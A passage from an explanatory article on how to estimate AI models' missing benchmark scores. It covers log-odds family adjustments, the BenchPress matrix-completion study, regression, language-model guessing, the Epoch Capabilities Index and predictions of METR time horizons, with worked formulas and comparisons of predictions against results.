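Terminal-Bench is easier to pick as the right benchmark once the answer is known. OpenAI lists AutomationBench under professional work, alongside BrowseComp and BenchCAD, and an analyst who followed that grouping could have estimated 20% or 51%. A more cautious analyst might have used all 24 benchmarks that have a usable pair of scores, leaving out scores of 100% and tests on which OpenAI changed Astra's setup. Their median gap is 0.45, which gives an estimate of 26%. That is 16 points too low, because Astra improved much more on AutomationBench than on a typical test.

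In a second family, shifting the log-odds overestimated the stronger model's score instead of underestimating it. R&D World (2026) compiled scores from Anthropic's published reports for Claude Opus 4.8 and the stronger Mythos 5. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and Mythos 5 scored 95.5%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test, Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. Adding the 6.9-point gap to that score gives an estimate of 76.1% for Mythos 5, while shifting the log-odds gives 86.0%. Mythos 5 actually scored 80.3%, so the log-odds estimate was 5.7 points too high, and a slope of 0.59 would have matched the actual score.

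Adding points was more accurate in both tests, but two cases are far too few to recommend it, and it would still fail for an anchor near 100%. More usefully, the actual score in both tests fell between the estimates for slopes of 0.5 and 1.5, which were 25% and 44% for AutomationBench and 79% and 91% for SWE-bench Pro. Those ranges are wide, but a single figure would have looked much more certain than it was.

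### What can make the adjustment fail

The method depends on equal elicitation, meaning that the testers tried equally hard to get good performance out of both models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness that had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The best public harness known to use the same model reached 62.2%. If an analyst used the first figure for an older model and the second for its successor, the apparent family gap would be 1.21 in log-odds, even though both figures came from the same model. Adding that gap to a 40% anchor would give an estimate of 69%.

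Launch pages sometimes have this problem. OpenAI ran Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with its own harness, which changes two settings, and on the coding benchmark FrontierCode with an extra message about writing clean code. An analyst can find these changes only in the footnotes.

If one model has a perfect score, the gap in log-odds is infinite. This happens on the original ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Astra 100%. Statisticians often avoid an infinite gap by adding half a success and half a failure to each model's count, but the gap then depends on the number of tasks in the test. With this adjustment, a perfect score has log-odds of 4.6 on a test with 50 tasks and 6.9 on one with 500.

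A ceiling can also be below 100% if the answer key has errors. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the score rose from 94.6% to 96.0%, a gap of 0.31. If 2% of the questions were faulty and the highest achievable score was 98%, the gap would be 0.55. Nobody can be sure how many questions are faulty, so it is much safer to use benchmarks on which both models score in the middle of the range.

Targeted training can make a model's gain on one test useless for predicting its gain on another. OpenAI reports that Astra combines better computer use with "targeted training for professional environments". That may be why its AutomationBench score rose much more than the median gap implied, though the launch page doesn't give enough detail to be sure.

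A developer can also choose not to train a model on a particular skill. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. The model still improved substantially at them, as you would expect if different skills draw on a shared general ability. In Anthropic's tests, it found software vulnerabilities about as successfully as Mythos 5 but was far behind at developing attacks that exploit them. An analyst who saw almost no gap between the two models in finding vulnerabilities, and assumed the same for exploiting them, would have greatly overestimated Opus 5.

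Contamination can distort a family gap in a similar way. OpenAI was concerned that its models had learned about the historical flaws used in ExploitBench, so it built a new version with flaws from the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on that version, compared with 78.5% on the original. The new flaws may have been harder to exploit, but part of the original score may also have come from memory.

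The assumption most likely to fail is that the newer model improved as much on the target task as on the related benchmark, or by a known multiple of that amount. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, scores rose by 0.4 points on LifeSciBench and by 42.2 points on Terminal-Bench Science, although both benchmarks test scientific work. If GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64.7% on the ten triage scenarios, Astra's estimated score, after a correction for guessing among the five options, would be 67% using the gap on HealthBench Professional and 91% using the gap on Terminal-Bench Science. A shared developer doesn't guarantee equal gains across tasks, and researchers need large collections of scores to test how much it improves the estimate.

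In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explicitly warned about carrying a gap from one task to another. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models that anyone can download with the leading closed ones. These models come from different developers, but the same problem applies to models of one family. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the long attack.

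AISI treats the result on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a particular cyber skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. Even so, the gap on one kind of cyber task was a poor predictor of the gap on another. Outside cybersecurity, AISI says that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn".

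## How are missing scores filled in from many models and benchmarks?

Matrix completion estimates the missing entries in a table of models' benchmark scores from a pattern in the known ones. Unlike the family adjustment, which starts from a single older model's result, it also uses the results of other developers' models on the same test.

In an invented example, three models have taken three tests, except that nobody has run Model 3 on Test B:

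| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Model 3 | 60% | ? | 50% |

Each model scores 10 points higher than the one above it, and scores on Test B are 10 points higher than on Test A. Either pattern gives an estimate of 70% for the missing score.

Real score tables are less regular because some models have particular strengths, such as CodeLlama's in programming. Matrix completion allows for this by giving each model and each benchmark a few extra numbers that describe how well the two match. Recommender systems use the same technique to estimate how much a viewer would like a film from that viewer's other ratings and the ratings of people with similar tastes.

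### The BenchPress data

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) built a matrix-completion method called BenchPress and tested it on a large table of public scores. They first collected scores for a few well-known recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from the developers' announcements and technical reports. Those documents usually list rivals' scores too, so each one led to more models and more documents. They filled some of the remaining gaps from public leaderboards.

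This produced a table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of its cells filled. The researchers then merged near-duplicates, such as the same model at two reasoning settings. Otherwise the method could have copied a missing score from an almost identical row, making the tests too easy. They then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with results for at least 8 models. That left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 of the 11,172 cells (23.3%) filled.

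The scores come from different testers, who used different prompts, harnesses and amounts of reasoning. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the harness alone can move a score by more than 5 points, and repeating the same test can move it by 1 to 3. BenchPress therefore estimates roughly what a developer or leaderboard would publish for a model, which may differ from what a hospital would measure with its own setup.

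The clinic manager couldn't add the triage scenarios to this table under the same rules, because Bean and colleagues tested only three models. But HealthBench is one of the 133 benchmarks, so BenchPress could fill in a missing HealthBench score for use in a family adjustment.

### From known scores to an estimate

BenchPress first converts percentages to log-odds, moving scores of 0% and 100% slightly inward so that their log-odds are finite. It leaves scores on other scales, such as the Codeforces programming rating, unchanged.

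It then standardises each benchmark's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. A score of +1 now means one standard deviation above the average model, whether the benchmark is easy or hard.

On this standardised scale, the estimate for one model on one benchmark is

estimate = μ + (model average − μ) + (benchmark average − μ) + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

Here μ is the average of all the known values in the table. The first bracket is the model offset, which measures how far the model is above or below the general level on the tests it has taken. The second is the benchmark offset, which does the same for the benchmark. Standardising has already set every benchmark's average to zero, so μ and the benchmark offset are zero too, and the formula reduces to

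estimate = model average + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The two-factor correction adds two products, u₁v₁ and u₂v₂, to the estimate, where u₁ and u₂ are the model's numbers and v₁ and v₂ are the benchmark's. Each product raises the estimate if its two numbers have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. For example, if the second factor separated coding from web search, u₂v₂ would raise a strong coding model's estimated scores on coding tests and lower them on search tests.

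Nobody sets these numbers by hand. A computer searches for the values that minimise

sum of (known value − estimate)² + 0.1 × (sum of all u² and v²)

The first part measures how badly the formula fits the known scores. The second is a penalty on large corrections, which keeps the estimate close to the model's average unless a larger correction improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty is necessary because the computer must fit 434 values of u and v to only 2,604 scores. If the v values are fixed, finding the best u values is an ordinary regression problem, and vice versa. The computer therefore alternates between the two until the values settle, a procedure called alternating least squares. BenchPress does this from ten random starting points and averages the results.

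The last step reverses the first two. BenchPress multiplies the estimate by the benchmark's standard deviation, adds back the benchmark's average, and converts the result from log-odds to a percentage.

Suppose scores on a benchmark have a mean log-odds of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.90, so an average model would score 55%. If a new model's standardised average on other tests is 0.80, its uncorrected log-odds would be 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.92, or 72%. If u₁ and u₂ are 0.5 and 0.6, and v₁ and v₂ are 0.2 and −0.5, the correction u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. This lowers the standardised score to 0.60, which gives log-odds of 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.74 and an estimate of 68%.

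Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two factors because two gave the lowest error on hidden scores in a simpler version of matrix completion. Two factors also gave the lowest error on the log-odds scale when they removed the 17 newest models and predicted each one from older models and some of its own scores. They also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variance in parts of the table with no gaps. This is weaker evidence because those parts are small. The one with 13 benchmarks has only six models, and two factors can fairly easily describe most of the differences among six models.

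### How close the estimates came

In the main test, the researchers hid a random half of each model's known scores and estimated them from the rest of the table. They repeated this with different random splits. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 points from guessing each benchmark's average (on the log-odds scale) for every model. On an August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's median error was 4.4 points.

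The log-odds step improved accuracy only slightly. The median error, as a share of the true score, was 7.77% with log-odds and 8.25% with raw percentages.

Someone choosing between two models may care more about which one scores higher than about their exact scores. When the true scores were at least five points apart and at least one of them was hidden, BenchPress put the models in the right order 92.1% of the time. Across all pairs, including near-ties, it was right 83.8% of the time.

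The main test is easier than estimating scores for a model that has just come out. Models in the table had 31 scores on average, so about 15 remained visible after the researchers hid half. The table also included models released after the one being estimated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed both advantages in a second test, which used 27 models released from early 2025 through GPT-5.1 that November. They estimated each model's scores using only a few of its own scores, chosen at random, and the scores of models released before it. For the typical model, the median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

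The first few scores clearly help, but the 2.57 is misleadingly low because the researchers counted each revealed score as an estimate with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores in the table, so when they revealed ten, almost half of its errors were automatically zero. Its reported median of 0.5 points can be no larger than the smallest of the 11 real errors. These zeros matter less for models with many scores. Among the ten models with at least 40, the typical median error was about 5.6 points with five known scores and 4.0 with ten, though these figures also include some automatic zeros. The test also leaves out any hidden score that the method couldn't estimate from the older models.

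Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for the best five benchmarks to run on a new model. They chose GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which gave a median error of 3.93 points across the whole table. A cheaper set gave a median error of 4.55 points. In both cases, they again counted the five known scores as perfect estimates, and they chose the benchmarks using the same scores on which they measured the error.

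An independent study, *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026), gives reason to be cautious about such short lists. Smola used an earlier version of the BenchPress data, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. He held out a tenth of the models at a time and estimated their other scores from their scores on up to five benchmarks, using a linear formula based on the correlations between tests. None of his six methods for choosing the five benchmarks did significantly better than choosing at random. Random choices explained only 12% of the variation in the held-out scores, and three of the methods did worse than guessing the average. On a complete table of 5,452 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, however, five well-chosen subjects explained 92% of the variation.

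Smola blames the gaps in the BenchPress data, which leave too few models with scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations reliably. His result doesn't contradict the 4.6 points, since he used a different formula, fewer known scores and a measure that gives large errors much more weight. But it suggests that the best five benchmarks in one table may not be the best five for the next model.

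### What a median error hides

A median error of 4.6 points means that half of the errors were larger, but it doesn't show how much larger. Suppose seven estimates are wrong by 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 20 and 35 points. The mean error is about 10 points, but the median is 4, and it would still be 4 if the two largest errors doubled.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the median partly because a few very large errors would dominate a mean. The typical error also varied about fortyfold between the easiest and hardest models to predict. The median error was below 15% of the true score (9 points on a score of 60%) for 74 of the 84 models, and larger, sometimes much larger, for the other ten.

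The researchers tested 16 factors that might explain these differences. They measured the error in points and as a percentage of the true score, and counted a factor as important only if its p-value was below 0.01 on both measures. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the factor made no difference.

Eight factors met this threshold. Benchmarks were easier to estimate when more models had taken them, when models' scores on them varied less, and when the table included another benchmark whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.85 with theirs. Removing all benchmarks on the same subject made no detectable difference. A maths test therefore helps estimate scores on another maths test only if the two sets of scores are correlated.

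A model's missing scores were easier to estimate when more of its other scores were known, when it scored higher overall and when it was a reasoning model. Estimates were also better when the table included a very similar model, meaning one whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the new model's. Including more recent models helped too. When the researchers estimated scores for the newest third of models from three known scores each, they got better results using the middle third of models by release date than using the oldest third.

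HealthBench looks like one of the harder benchmarks to estimate. Its strongest correlation in the table was −0.79, with GraphWalks, a test of following links through a long text. Getting better at GraphWalks is unlikely to make a model worse at health conversations. A correlation in this analysis can rest on as few as five models, so this one may only reflect which models happened to have both scores. If the manager used BenchPress to estimate a missing HealthBench score, she should expect a less reliable result than for a popular maths or science test.

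### What the same-provider test means for family adjustments

One of the factors that missed the threshold, whether the data includes other models from the same provider, is relevant to the family method. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed those models (for a GPT model, all the other OpenAI models) and estimated the scores again. The p-value was 0.011 for percentage error and 0.094 for error in points. They conclude that BenchPress relies on models with similar scores, regardless of who made them.

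That conclusion is stronger than the test can support. A p-value of 0.011 only just misses a threshold of 0.01, and missing it doesn't show that there was no effect. The test also left BenchPress with half of the target model's own scores and other developers' results on the same benchmarks. A rival model with nearly the same strengths can stand in for a missing relative.

An analyst who adjusts a single anchor result often has no such substitute. The provider test provides little evidence of how accurate that adjustment would be, because BenchPress never had to predict from a related model's result alone.

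It does suggest that an analyst with results for many models can choose an anchor from outside the new model's family. If a competitor's model has scored almost the same as the new model on many other tests, its result on the target task may be as good a starting point as the result of an older model from the new model's family, or a better one if that older model is two years old.

Other evidence suggests that related models provide some extra information. When Smola held out whole model families in three other tables of scores, his estimates for them were usually less accurate.

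### A trust score and a range for each estimate

Some estimates are much better than others, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small neural network to predict how large each estimate's error would be. One set of inputs measures how much BenchPress and a dozen other methods disagree about the missing score. The other describes the evidence in the table, such as how many scores the model has and how closely the benchmark correlates with others. The network is not given the hidden score itself.

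The network's reliability ratings work well for picking out the more accurate estimates. The median error was 1.83 points among the 20% of estimates rated most reliable, and 3.10 among the top 60%. A developer could accept those estimates and spend its testing budget on the rest.

The researchers also convert the predicted error into a trust score, which is the probability that the true score lies within a chosen distance of the estimate. To calculate it, they group hidden scores with similar predicted errors and find the fraction of estimates in each group that fell within that distance.

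They use the same predicted error to set a 90% prediction interval around each estimate:

interval = estimate ± q × predicted error

They choose q so that the interval would have contained the true score in 90% of the other test cases. The resulting intervals were about 27 points wide, compared with about 20 points for 80% coverage. With 90% coverage, an estimate of 68% would have a range of about 54% to 82%, which is much wider than a reader might expect from the median error of 4.6 points.

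Adding results for more models narrows the range. In a separate check on 23 well-covered benchmarks, the researchers revealed only a few models' scores on each benchmark and hid the rest. The median width of an 80% interval fell from 32.3 points with five models to 23.0 with twenty. The triage study has only three models, so an interval for a fourth would probably be even wider than with five.

All these intervals come from hiding scores in an existing table, so they may be too narrow for a new model much stronger than any in the table.

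### Regression on related benchmarks

Regression is a simpler alternative to matrix completion. For each target benchmark, the version in the BenchPress study selects up to seven benchmarks whose scores best predict it. It fits a separate line relating each one's scores to the target's, then averages the estimates from these lines, giving more weight to the lines that fit better.

This regression was about as accurate as BenchPress, with a median error of 4.66 points on the log-odds scale. But it gave no estimate for 16% of the hidden scores, because it requires at least five models in common between two benchmarks and a reasonably good fit. The skipped scores are probably harder to predict than average, so the comparison slightly favors regression.

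This method lets an analyst see exactly where an estimate comes from and reject a link that makes no sense. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the example of a 0.99 correlation between GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web search. Only five models had taken both, and all five were among the strongest available. In a group that small, the best model overall tends to come first on both tests, even if the tests have little else in common.

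Ruan and colleagues' capability formula was less accurate on this table, with a median error of 5.94 points. It needs values for a fixed group of benchmarks, here the eight with the most scores, while BenchPress can use whichever scores a model has.

### Estimates for models that handle images

*Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies matrix completion to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It uses a version called probabilistic matrix factorisation, which also describes each model and each benchmark with a short list of numbers. The method draws many sets of these numbers that are consistent with the known scores, rather than choosing a single best set. Each set gives an estimate of every missing score. The average of a score's estimates is the final estimate, and their spread indicates how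 uncertain it is. Zhao and colleagues suggest first running the tests with the most uncertain estimates, and found that this quickly reduced the error in the remaining estimates.

Matrix factorisation has trouble with a brand-new model, which may have only one or two scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, try to make up for this with written information. Their system searches for model cards, papers and user feedback from around the model's release, removes any benchmark scores and converts the text into numbers that the factorisation can use. A language model, GPT-5.1, then compares the resulting estimate with the scores of the new model's relatives and of other models with similar results. It proposes a correction and rates its confidence in that correction from 0 to 1:

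final estimate = statistical estimate + confidence × correction

In one example, the statistical method estimated that the model InternVL3-78B would score 95.65 on a test of image understanding. An earlier related model had scored 88.4, and models of similar size had scored between 86.8 and 88.2. The system lowered the estimate to 88.65, which was 0.15 points from the actual score. Wang and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the system, so it doesn't show how well the system usually works.

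For that, they used a table of 285 models and 28 benchmarks. They kept all the scores of the 194 models released before January 2025 and hid 95% of the scores of the 91 newer ones, leaving an average of 1.4 known scores per new model. The mean errors were:

| Method | Mean error in points |
|---|---|
| Language model given only descriptions | 16.55 |
| Average of the model's mean and the benchmark's mean | 9.74 |
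| Regression based on Maia Polo and colleagues' method | 8.98 |
| Matrix factorisation, following Zhao and colleagues | 8.18 |
| STAR's matrix factorisation with written information | 6.47 |
| Full STAR system | 5.69 |

These figures are means, so they aren't comparable with BenchPress's medians. With so few known scores, ordinary matrix factorisation was only 1.6 points better than a simple average. STAR did considerably better, but text accounts for only part of the improvement. On a combined measure that gives more weight to large errors, the method from Zhao and colleagues had an error of 10.50, compared with 9.00 for STAR's factorisation before it used any text. Adding text lowered STAR's error to 8.21, and GPT-5.1's corrections lowered it to 7.22.

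Comparing the new model with other models in its family contributed 0.23 of that last improvement. The gain is small but fits the idea that these models are more useful when the new model has hardly any scores of its own.

Adding written information can also make estimates worse. For models whose architecture was absent from the earlier data, it raised the combined error from 9.81 to 10.64, although GPT-5.1's corrections then lowered it to 9.19. When Wang and colleagues hid every score on whole groups of benchmarks, such as maths or reading text in images, matrix factorisation failed almost completely, with an average combined error of 44. STAR's average was 17, which is still too large for most decisions.

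### Asking a language model to guess

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to estimate the hidden scores directly. For each one, they gave it the target model's known scores and examples from up to five other models. The examples came from the models whose known scores correlated most closely with the target's, and included those models' results on the target benchmark. They asked for a quick numerical estimate without explanation.

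GPT-5.5's median error was 3.50 points when the prompt included the real names of the models and benchmarks, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress on the same scores. When the researchers replaced the names with neutral labels, GPT-5.5's error rose to 4.70, about the same as BenchPress's.

The 1.2-point advantage from names has two possible explanations, which the experiment can't separate. GPT-5.5 may have used general information about the models and tests, for example that one developer's models are good at coding or that a certain benchmark is unusually hard. An expert would use the same information, and it could also help with a new model. But the hidden scores were public, and many were on the internet long before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so GPT-5.5 may have reproduced some of them from its training data.

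STAR's comparison partly avoids this problem. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.1's knowledge ended in September 2024, before any of the models whose scores it had to estimate were released. In that test, a language model given only descriptions had a mean error of 16.55 points, worse than simple averages. The two experiments used different models and benchmarks, but together they suggest that GPT-5.5 needed the scores of similar models to do as well as it did.

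An analyst can easily try this method because it needs only a prompt and a handful of scores. But GPT-5.5 can't have memorised results for models released after its training data ended, so its error with the names hidden, 4.70 points, is a more realistic guide to how well it would estimate their scores.

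## How does a single capability index predict an unmeasured result?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) describes each model with a single number, whereas matrix completion uses several. An analyst can convert that number into an expected score on any benchmark in the index. Analysts have used the ECI, and a similar index at Anthropic, to predict how new models would do on a slow set of software tests, and these predictions can be compared with real results.

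### Comparing models that took different tests

Item response theory is a statistical method from education research for comparing students who took different exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers, so 60% on a hard exam counts for more than 60% on an easy one. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where puzzles can have ratings as players do.

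*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to AI models by treating each benchmark as a single question scored from 0 to 100%. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven per model. Models that had taken several benchmarks linked those benchmarks to each other.

Suppose Model X scored 73% on an easy test, Model Y scored 50% on a hard one, and neither took the other's test. Model Z took both, scoring 50% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. In log-odds, X is 1 above Z on the easy test, and Y is 1 above Z on the hard test. If the same gain in capability raises the log-odds equally on both tests, X and Y are equally capable, and X should score about 50% on the hard test. A real fit combines many such comparisons and also estimates how much the log-odds on each test rise with capability.

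The public index uses the same approach with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### Reading an expected score off a curve

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the index:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI value), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The log-odds of the expected score are α(C − D), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

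The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which converts to an expected score of 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model's expected score is 59%. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

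The formula also gives the slope for a family adjustment. If a single number determined both scores, the log-odds gap between two models on ARC-AGI would be 0.21/0.08, or about 2.6, times their gap on WeirdML.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores alone. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Each value comes with a range. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4.

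Ho and colleagues measured how well the curves matched actual scores using R², the share of the variation in scores that the curves account for. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than guessing the average score every time. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues had fitted the curves to these same scores, so the R² values don't show how well the curves would predict missing ones.

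The clinic manager can't read a triage score off any of these curves, because the ten scenarios aren't in the index.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR is a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the time horizon, which measures a model's ability by how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The 80% time horizon is the same measure for an 80% chance, so it is always shorter.

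A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026). Models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they can do. The tasks used to measure the horizon are also mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the figure wouldn't apply directly to triage.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula:

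chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same curve as in the ECI, with ln h as the model's capability and ln t as the task's difficulty. The difference is that METR bases difficulty on human working times instead of estimating it from models' scores. Setting the chance of success to 80% gives

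80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1, and about a tenth when β is 0.6.

Each evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't test every model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a result. Developers usually publish other benchmark scores on launch day, so an analyst can try to estimate a model's time horizon from those.

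### From index points to hours

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models in METR's data. The result was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The C in this formula is on their original scale, where GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The formula then gives a horizon of 181 minutes. METR measured 138 minutes with the tasks it used in 2025 and 214 minutes with an expanded set in January 2026.

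On the remaining 40% of models, the index predicted METR's results with an R² of 0.85. The science benchmark GPQA Diamond reached 0.75 on its own, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, even though it tests coding. The index, which combines many benchmarks, was therefore a better predictor than most single ones. METR's results were not among the benchmarks in the index when it launched, so the comparison wasn't circular.

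### Predictions and results

In December 2025, Epoch AI used the index to predict 50% horizons for three new models. As Mordi reported on the news site AIgazine, the predictions were 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. The R² between the index and METR's results was 0.92.

In February 2026, a forecaster on an online forum estimated the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to Epoch AI's data, fitted a version of the index to ten benchmarks of agent work and difficult reasoning, and related it to the horizons of eight models. Codex had scores on only three benchmarks and Opus on four, and the only one they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0. Codex scored slightly higher there, 65% to 63%, but the fit gave Opus a much longer horizon, largely because of its very high score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2.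 The forecaster didn't trust that result and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. After the forecaster added them, ARC-AGI-2 appeared easier than before and the coding test SWE-bench Pro appeared harder. Opus's best score then counted for much less, and Codex came out slightly ahead of Opus in the new fit.

Anthropic's index first appeared in its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. It follows Epoch AI's method but adds Anthropic's own benchmarks. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so its values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

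In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant read the index values off Anthropic's chart and fitted a line relating them to the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The R² for the 50% horizon was above 0.99. The predicted horizon for Mythos Preview was 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%.

The table compares the predictions with METR's results. The results for the first five models reflect a correction made in March 2026. The predictions for Opus 4.6 and Codex are the forecaster's original guesses.

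| Model | Success rate | Predicted | METR's result | Result ÷ prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 4.9 h | 3.7 h | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 3.5 h | 5.9 h | 1.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% | 2.6 h | 4.9 h | 1.88 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 8.25 h | 5.8 h | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 8.7 h | 12.0 h | 1.38 |
| Mythos Preview | 80% | 5.5 h | 3.1 h | 0.56 |
| Mythos Preview | 50% | 40.3 h | at least 16 h | not known |

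The six predictions with a definite result were wrong by factors of 1.3 to 1.9, three too high and three too low. They were accurate enough to show that these models could handle tasks lasting hours rather than minutes, but not to reliably identify the best model. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest of Epoch AI's three predictions but the lowest result.

### How firm are METR's figures?

Some of the apparent error comes from uncertainty in METR's measurement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a result for Claude Opus 4.5 of 289 minutes with the older tasks (interval 110 to 1,268) and 320 minutes with the newer tasks (interval 170 to 729). Epoch AI's prediction of 2.6 hours, or 156 minutes, falls inside the first interval and just below the second.

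The change of tasks also makes the GPT-5.2 comparison less fair. METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Epoch AI had based its predictions on the older figures, so GPT-5.2 might have come closer to 3.5 hours on the older tasks. The change can't explain the miss on Opus 4.5, whose horizon was already 4.8 hours on the older tasks.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow and lengthened strong models' 50% horizons. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The forecaster used the uncorrected figures in February, which may explain part of the overestimate for Codex. But even if the correction lowered Codex's result by the full 20%, the uncorrected figure would have been about 7.3 hours, still below the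 guess of 8.25.

A few tasks can also change the measured horizon a lot. Opus 4.6's horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes on all of METR's tasks but only 7 hours 11 minutes on its private ones. METR traces almost all of this gap to a handful of public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. On the private tasks alone, the guess of 8.7 hours would have been too high instead of too low.

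Mythos Preview was harder still to measure, because METR had few tasks that were long enough. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had to estimate the human time for 26 of those. The longest takes 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the collection as "nearly saturated", and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A result of "at least 16 hours" is as compatible with a prediction of 17 hours as with the actual prediction of 40.3.

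The 80% horizon was still within range. METR measured it at 3 hours 6 minutes, well short of the predicted 5.5 hours, but it tested an early version of the model from February or March, while the index value was for the version Anthropic launched on 7 April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a follow-up by the same consultant, points out that AISI found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. The launch version might therefore have done better on METR's tasks too, but METR has not published a result for it.

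The 80% figure also depends on the shape of the curve. When METR tried other reasonable curves on earlier models, some 80% horizons rose by as much as 100%. Doubling the Mythos Preview result would put it above 6 hours. Because the model version is different and the curve is uncertain, the comparison gives little evidence for or against the prediction.

### Why a fit above 0.9 can miss by so much

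An R² of 0.92 sounds more precise than it is, because it describes the fit to the logarithm of the horizon. METR's January table includes new figures for seven models, ranging from 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. Their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.73. If an index predicts the logarithms for a group like this with an R² of 0.92, the typical error is

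1.73 × √(1 − 0.92) = 0.49

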